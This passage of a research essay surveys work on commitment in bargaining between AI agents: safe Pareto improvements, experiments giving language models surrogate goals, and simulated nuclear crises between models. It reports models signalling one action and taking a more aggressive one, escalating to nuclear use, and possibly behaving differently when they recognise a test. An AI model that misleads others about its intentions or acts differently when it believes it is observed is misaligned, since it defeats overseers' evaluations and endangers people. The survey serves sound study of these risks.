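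The decisions are sealed because otherwise Alice could announce early that she was certain to keep her commitment, which would start another race. Anyone who learns a decision before the deadline can cancel the commitment, which discourages leaks. But Alice could get around this by publicly stating her decision and paying a reliable intermediary to seal it. Bob could also drive on despite being second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness.

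The protocol still rewards whoever registers first. It is meant to limit agents to a single race at the start and to leave the loser enough time to yield. The larger difficulty is persuading agents to use it, since those who can bind themselves elsewhere don't need to wait. Registration also can't help with commitments that an agent made in its own code before it knew about the protocol.

### Staying open to new ideas

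*Open-minded updatelessness*, by Macé, Clifton and Kollin, deals with agents that committed themselves before they had thought of everything relevant. Failing to think of a possibility is different from being unsure whether it is true. An ordinary updateless agent keeps relying on its original probabilities, which leave out anything it hadn't thought of. An open-minded one revises those probabilities when it becomes aware of something new, then asks whether its commitment would still have been good. LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* describes this as allowing some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence.

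In the bridge game, suppose A adopted Firm because it was 98 per cent sure that B would be Flexible. If A then learns that B is Firm, it keeps its commitment and crashes, because it had already allowed for that unlikely possibility. But suppose A had never considered that other agents might commit for the same reasons it did. When it does consider this, it decides that it should have put the chance of a Firm opponent at 10 per cent from the start. At that probability, Firm would have been worth −5.5 on average and Flexible 1.7, so A drops its commitment.

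One reader objected that any way of revoking a commitment reduces its value. The reply was that the agent loses no expected value by dropping a commitment that its revised starting probabilities show to be a mistake. Both points seem right. The agent avoids some foolish commitments, but a rival who knows it is open-minded has a reason to supply it with new ideas that would make it back down. The agent would need to judge whether an idea deserved weight from the start or only seems important because a rival has just suggested it.

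DiGiovanni thinks open-mindedness would help when two agents' demands conflict only because one of them had never considered some other fair way of dividing things. In the electricity example, the two systems might discover each other's idea of fairness and settle on a compromise. But open-mindedness does not remove the incentive to avoid being influenced by each other, which agents can have even after considering every possibility.

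### The double use of commitment

Hammond and colleagues call the ability to make credible commitments "dual-use", because it makes both cooperation and threats easier. An AI system could commit to erasing private information that someone reveals to it, which a person can't reliably do. A criminal who locks a victim's files could use the same ability to guarantee the files' return after payment, so more victims would pay. A government with AI-controlled weapons could credibly attach more complicated demands to its threats.

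They add that people may hand such decisions to machines to be believed, as with automated nuclear retaliation. Keeping a person involved doesn't always prevent mistakes. In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane and killed both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but trusted the system.

Hammond and colleagues recommend keeping people in control where the stakes are high, and designing agents that can renegotiate commitments when circumstances change. They also suggest building trust in ways that are harder to use for threats. For example, if every agent had a unique identifier, others could keep track of its behavior. An agent could use its record to make threats more believable, but to build that record it would have to carry out some threats to its own detriment and escape punishment for them.

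These measures reduce the number of dangerous commitments but can't prevent every conflict between commitments. DiGiovanni would leave most questions of bargaining strategy to more capable AI systems and concentrate for now on making failed bargains less harmful. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, have the same purpose.

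## Language-model agents: redirected threats and simulated crises

A surrogate goal changes what happens when a threat fails but leaves the rest of the bargaining unchanged. Tobias Baumann proposed the idea in 2017. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) explains it with the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. His rival Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market. If Bob's agent refuses and Alice carries out her threat, she wastes $100 and his business suffers.

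Bob therefore gives his agent an additional goal, which makes it care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice can now threaten to burn the money instead. This threat is as likely to work as the original and would cost her the same to carry out. But if the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob loses nothing.

Suppose the agent gives in to six such threats in ten, and the advertisements would do $1,000 of damage. Without the surrogate goal, the advertisements run in the other four cases, so each threat costs Bob an average of $400 in damage, on top of what he loses by leaving the market. If Alice switches to burning money, Bob avoids the $400 but still leaves the market six times in ten.

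A policy of refusing every threat would protect Bob from both, but it would leave Alice worse off, and she might respond by committing herself first. The surrogate goal doesn't leave her worse off, and Bob doesn't have to work out how strong her position is. He does have to convince her that his agent really cares about burnt money. Even then, she has no reason to prefer the harmless threat to the harmful one. Bob could give her a reason by making his agent slightly less willing to give in to threats of hostile advertising, but a rival who didn't know about the surrogate goal would then face a more stubborn agent than Bob wanted.

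Two threats that cost the same in dollars may also differ in legal risk and in who can carry them out. Someone who spreads false rumours about a business risks a lawsuit, while someone who burns their own money usually doesn't, so the surrogate goal could attract people who would never have made the original threat. Anyone with $100 can burn it, including a stranger who couldn't run an advertising campaign. To avoid rewarding such people, the agent has to judge what they could otherwise have threatened.

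### Improvements that don't depend on who would have won

Economists call a change a *Pareto improvement* if it leaves nobody worse off and somebody better off. In 2022 Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the *safe Pareto improvement*, a change to a game that is certain to be a Pareto improvement no matter how the players would have played the original game.

The certainty matters because players often disagree about what would have happened. In the bridge game, if each owner had been almost sure that the other would yield, both would have turned down the coin toss that could have prevented the crash. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require them to agree about who would have won.

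It does require assumptions about how people play. One is that nobody chooses an action that is worse than some alternative whatever the others do, so deleting such actions makes no difference. Another is that people play two games the same way if the games have the same structure, meaning that we can turn each player's payoffs in one game into their payoffs in the other by multiplying them by a positive number and adding a constant. Players then gain by switching to a new game if every outcome is better for everyone than the matching outcome of the old one. A surrogate goal is a special case, because the agent bargains as before and the only outcome that changes is the one in which Alice carries out her threat.

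DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, apply the idea to programs that read each other's code. Each program has default instructions and a routine for renegotiating:

1. It checks whether the other program can renegotiate too. If not, it follows its default instructions.
2. It works out what would happen if both programs followed their defaults.
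3. If both programs propose the same improvement on that outcome, it plays its part in the improvement.
4. Otherwise it takes its default action.

In their example, two AI assistants arrange a meeting between two people. One slot is worth 3 to the first person and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its person's favourite slot, there is no meeting and both people get 0. If the assistants are programs that renegotiate, they can fall back on the third slot.

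DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, each player will prefer some program that renegotiates, even though a player might worry that willingness to renegotiate looks like weakness. Players must choose to renegotiate when they expect to do equally well either way, and they must be certain that nobody will punish renegotiation. The second condition means that if two programs can't agree on an improvement, each responds to the other exactly as it would have responded to the other's default instructions.

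Under similar assumptions, each player is also guaranteed at least their lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes, which are those where no player can do better without another doing worse. In the bridge game that payoff is −1, which a truck gets by giving way while the other drives on. Two Firm programs would then each get at least −1 instead of −100.

But if the owners expect this, handing in Firm is no longer risky. Against another Firm it does no worse than Flexible would, and against Flexible it gets 5 instead of 2. Owners who would have settled for the coin toss might all hand in Firm and end up with −1. The improvement is safe for any given pair of default programs, but it may change which defaults people choose. A new game with the same structure as the old one avoids this problem, because a crash is still as bad as before relative to the other outcomes.

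### Promises that others can check afterwards

A rival can believe in an agent's surrogate goal only if it can see how the agent makes decisions, which is hardly possible when people decide in their own heads. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) therefore studies *ex post verifiable* commitments, which are promises whose breach others can detect by watching the game. A court can enforce such promises, and people who break them can lose their reputation.

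The simplest commitment is *disarmament*, a promise never to take a certain action. Players who can prove what they would have done by default can also promise to do something else that depends on that default. In a *token game*, the players first promise what they will really do for each combination of written moves, and then write their moves on pieces of paper.

In one example, two countries dispute part of a sea route that melting ice has opened. Each can claim it by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy.

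| What the countries choose | Payoffs if they act on it | Average payoffs if they write it down |
|---|---|---|
| Both announce | 2, 2 | 3.2, 3.2 |
| One sends its navy, the other announces | 5, 0 | 5, 2 |
| Both send their navies | −10, −10 | −4, −4 |

The last column multiplies each payoff by 0.6 and adds 2, so the games have the same structure. (The paper prints −5.5 in the bottom row, which doesn't fit its own rule.) The extra value comes from claims to the whole route. A country that made such a claim alone would face international outrage, but if both countries make that claim and only one sends its navy, that country gets 8 and the other gets −1, for a total of 7 instead of 5. When one country writes "navy" and the other writes "announce", they draw lots. The country that wrote "navy" has a two-in-three chance of getting 8, so it averages 5 and the other averages 2.

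When both papers read "navy", the countries can reach −4 by tossing a coin. On heads both make announcements, and on tails both send their navies. They have promised to fight if the coin lands tails, even though both would rather not once it does. If they expect each other to break this promise, writing "navy" becomes less risky and the two games no longer match. The arrangement halves the chance of war in this case but still relies on a commitment to do something disastrous.

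Every time the countries play, observers can check whether a country has kept a promise never to send the navy. Unless an attack comes, however, they cannot check a promise to retaliate. That promise still counts as verifiable in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's sense, because a breach would be visible if an attack came. Each round of a token game likewise tests only the promise attached to the papers that turned up.

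Threats that involve a lottery are harder to check. A defender that promised to retaliate with probability 0.21 and then does nothing may have followed an honest draw. Public sources of randomness or cryptographic coin tosses solve this by letting everyone see the draw, but they don't help when nobody is left to enforce the promise.

### Turning a crash into a debt

In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026), the players can also burn value, pay each other or make deals with outsiders. In one example, a game of Chicken, a driver who dares gets 5 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, they get 3 each, and if both dare, they crash and get −9 each. Every outcome except the crash is worth 6 in total, so payments between the drivers can't improve on the game.

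The drivers can use an outside bettor. They write their moves on paper and promise that, whatever they wrote, they will actually choose an outcome worth 6 in total. They then pay each other until each has what the written moves would have given them. If both wrote "dare", each must end up with −9, so together they owe the bettor 24, the difference between 6 and −18. They sell the right to this payment in advance and split the price equally.

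If each driver writes "dare" one time in six, the bettor collects 24 in one game in 36, so the right is worth two-thirds per game on average. The drivers never crash, and their combined average rises from 5⅓ to 6, the most they could get.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that some arrangement like this exists for almost any game in which the players' interests are not completely opposed, provided that a bettor will pay something for the right. In their tests on 50,000 random two-player games of each size from three to nine actions per player, payments between players made improvements substantially more common and more valuable than earlier methods had. But players often have to bargain over which of several possible improvements to adopt, and payments tended to make that bargaining harder.

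These schemes assume that people can transfer any amount of value without loss. This is roughly true in many commercial disputes, but no payment could hurt a country as much as a nuclear war, so no debt could substitute for the war.

### Teaching a language model to care about burnt money

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give language models surrogate goals, and knew of no earlier experiments with such goals. They generated 101 scenarios with GPT-4 and corrected them by hand. In one, a fraudulent company called ScamCo wants a restaurant owner to buy an expensive listing in its directory. ScamCo threatens to spread damaging rumours about the restaurant in one version, and to burn the same amount of its own money in another. Each scenario also had a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas.

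The models had to decide whether to give in. Since their answers varied, the researchers collected 20 for each scenario and measured how often a model gave in. In early trials some models seemed never to give in, which would have made the surrogate goal trivial to achieve, and even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers rewrote the instructions to correct both problems before comparing four methods:

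- *Prompting* explains surrogate goals to the model and tells it to adopt one.
- *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, on examples that answer a threat to burn money as the model would have answered the ordinary threat.
- The *three-step method* uses separate conversations. The model decides whether a text contains a threat to burn money, rewrites it as the ordinary threat it stands for, and then responds to the rewritten text.
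- A variant of the three-step method uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The last conversation in the three-step method doesn't mention surrogate goals, because a model that knows a threat is harmless might be less willing to give in to it.

The researchers then tested whether a model with the surrogate goal gave in to threats to burn money as often as the original model had given in to ordinary threats. They also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn for reasons other than a threat. An agent with a badly designed surrogate goal might, for instance, waste its owner's resources campaigning against artists who burn banknotes. The changes in the table are rough conversions from squared errors.

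| Method | Match with responses to ordinary threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 percentage points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |
| Prompting, with reasoning before the answer | Much worse | A little over 5 points |
| Prompting, with an immediate answer | Much worse | Over 10 points |

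Prompting also made Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus do much worse on standard tests of ability, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 showed no such drop, and the other methods had little or no effect on scores. Oesterheld and colleagues concluded that the three-step method was best overall, although GPT-3.5 refused to rewrite many of the threats, leaving responses for only 55 of the 101 scenarios.

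The experiment tested only the target of the threat, so it doesn't show that a threatener like Alice would switch to burning money. A rival who could inspect the three-step program would see that surrogate goals don't affect the final decision, but would still have to know that Bob was running it. The scenarios were also simple, with an obvious harmless version of each threat and only two possible responses. A real target might answer hostile advertising with a campaign of its own, and it isn't clear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. The models are old, too, since the fine-tuning took place in April 2024.

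### Nuclear crises between language models

Schwartz and Horowitz asked people how they would respond to a threat backed by a computer, while Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had language models threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear states. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

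Both models moved at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. On every turn, each model publicly signalled what it intended to do, then privately chose an action, which could be different. Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's chosen action with a more violent one to represent an accident, and only that model was told.

Actions matched signals about 70 per cent of the time overall, 72 to 75 per cent for Claude and GPT-5.2, and 50 per cent for Gemini. Claude did what it had signalled in 84 per cent of its low-level actions, but 70 per cent of its middle-level actions and 60 per cent of its high-level ones were more aggressive than it had announced. An opponent that took Claude's signals for bluffs would have made the most dangerous kind of error, underestimating how aggressively Claude would act.

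In one game, GPT-5.2 signalled a nuclear move on turn 18 but carried out only a conventional one. On turn 19 it signalled a larger nuclear campaign and chose it, and an accident turned the campaign into all-out war. Gemini had noticed the earlier gaps between GPT-5.2's signals and actions and forecast a conventional attack.

These signals are easier to test than a deterrent threat, because the same turn shows whether the model's action matched its signal. To judge whether threats worked, Payne looked at 268 nuclear-level actions, including alerts and threats as well as strikes. Opponents de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that reached tactical nuclear use. Payne concluded that nuclear threats rarely deterred, and that the few that did came from models that had already shown they would follow through.

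The 25 per cent figure leaves out any threat that kept an opponent from escalating. It also needs to be compared with how often opponents de-escalated after conventional moves. A rate of 10 per cent would mean that nuclear moves helped, while 40 per cent would mean that they made things worse. Another of Payne's results suggests that a threat could achieve little. Eight of the options were concessions of some kind, and no model chose any of them in any game, although losing models sometimes reduced the violence.

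Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. Against other models, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games without a deadline and won six of its eight games with one. Payne acknowledged that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so something else in those scenarios might explain the difference.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, isolated the effect in a much simpler game, where each model either attacks or does nothing and the first attack ends the game. When two players didn't know how long the game would last, 65 per cent of games ended in an attack. When Chupilkin told them there would be exactly ten rounds, all 80 games ended in an attack. The models often explained these attacks by reasoning backwards from the last round, as Selten had done with the chain store. When they could exchange messages, only 42.5 per cent of games ended in an attack, although the messages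 weren't binding. The models may have been repeating theory from the books they were trained on, so their agreement with it is weak evidence that the theory is right.

### The same question five times

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations instead of having them play out a crisis. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied which country the model was advising and added sentences to some scenarios, which produced 9,514 prompts. Each model answered every prompt five times, with the possible answers in random order.

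In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The share of answers that recommended either threatening or using them ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. By contrast, GPT-5.2, which took part in both studies, used tactical nuclear weapons in 64 per cent of its games in Payne's simulation. Part of the gap is because a game gives a model many chances to use nuclear weapons. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, and a model with a 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use them at least once in slightly more than a quarter of such games. The rest may be because the crises got worse as they went on, or because the models had an opponent to beat.

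All five answers agreed on only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. The figure was 25 per cent for DeepSeek and 72 per cent for Gemini. On 24 per cent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Despite its consistency, Gemini recommended nuclear use more often than any other model.

Models recommended a nuclear option 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that this difference may be partly reasonable, since countries have different nuclear policies. Adding sentences that said the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised DeepSeek's rate by 8.3 percentage points and GPT-5.2's by 4.2, but had no significant effect on five of the eight models. Jensen and colleagues caution that their findings apply only to the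 versions they tested, and developers have since released newer models.

### Testing a commitment without its consequences

A program's owner can run it repeatedly in a simulated nuclear attack, without anyone dying, to see what order it gives. This lets the owner observe a choice the program would never face if its threat succeeded. It is close to putting a prime minister through a real attack 20 times, which nobody can do.

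A few runs may be enough to show that a threat is credible. The attacker in the two-move game holds back if it thinks the chance of retaliation is above one in five. If the program retaliates in both of two independent runs, the attacker can be fairly confident that the chance is high enough, because a program with a one-in-five chance would do this only 4 per cent of the time. Showing that the program is safe takes far more runs. Its owner would need about 3,000 simulated false alarms without any retaliation to be 95 per cent confident that the program retaliates after fewer than one false alarm in a thousand.

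A program that retaliates in only some runs can still deter, like a defender bound to Schelling's lottery. But Schelling's defender chose its odds of retaliating, while nobody chose the odds for the benchmark's models, and those odds changed with the name of the country.

Twenty-one games are too few to support many of the conclusions one might draw from them. For example, Payne argued that a crisis can escalate faster when both sides find each other credible. The evidence includes a game in which Claude played itself, first used nuclear weapons on turn 4, and finished on turn 7. But GPT-5.2 also had high credibility when it played itself, and that game lasted 40 turns.

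The wording of the prompts may also explain some of the behaviour. Claude justified a strategic nuclear threat by citing its instructions, which said that "this opportunity may not come again". The instructions described one of the leaders as unpredictable, so what looks like a model's own character may come partly from the prompt.

The stakes were artificial too, since a model that started a nuclear war lost only a game. Payne suggests that models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev, and they may also lack the anger that Kroon thought could make a rational leader retaliate. Such a lack would matter if the models stand in for human leaders, but less if the owner means to put the same program in charge of a real decision, because the program will have no more fear or anger than it had in the test.

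A program might also recognise that it is in a test. It might then launch its weapons because it thinks nobody will die, or hold back because it expects someone to grade its restraint, so we can't tell which way the results are biased. A rival also has to worry that a dishonest owner could train a program to retaliate in tests and do nothing in a real attack. The test is convincing only if the program can't tell a test from a real attack, just as the agent in Bomb can't tell whether it is the predictor's simulation. But such a program might also mistake a real attack for a test.

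Payne's models could choose freely on every turn, so his simulation measured their inclinations and did not test whether they would keep a commitment. A direct test would give a model a policy of retaliation, have an opponent attack anyway, and record how often the model retaliated when doing so would clearly achieve nothing. The surrogate-goal experiment came closer because it gave models a new disposition and measured whether they acted on it. But at worst, that disposition required them to give in to someone who was threatening to burn their own money.
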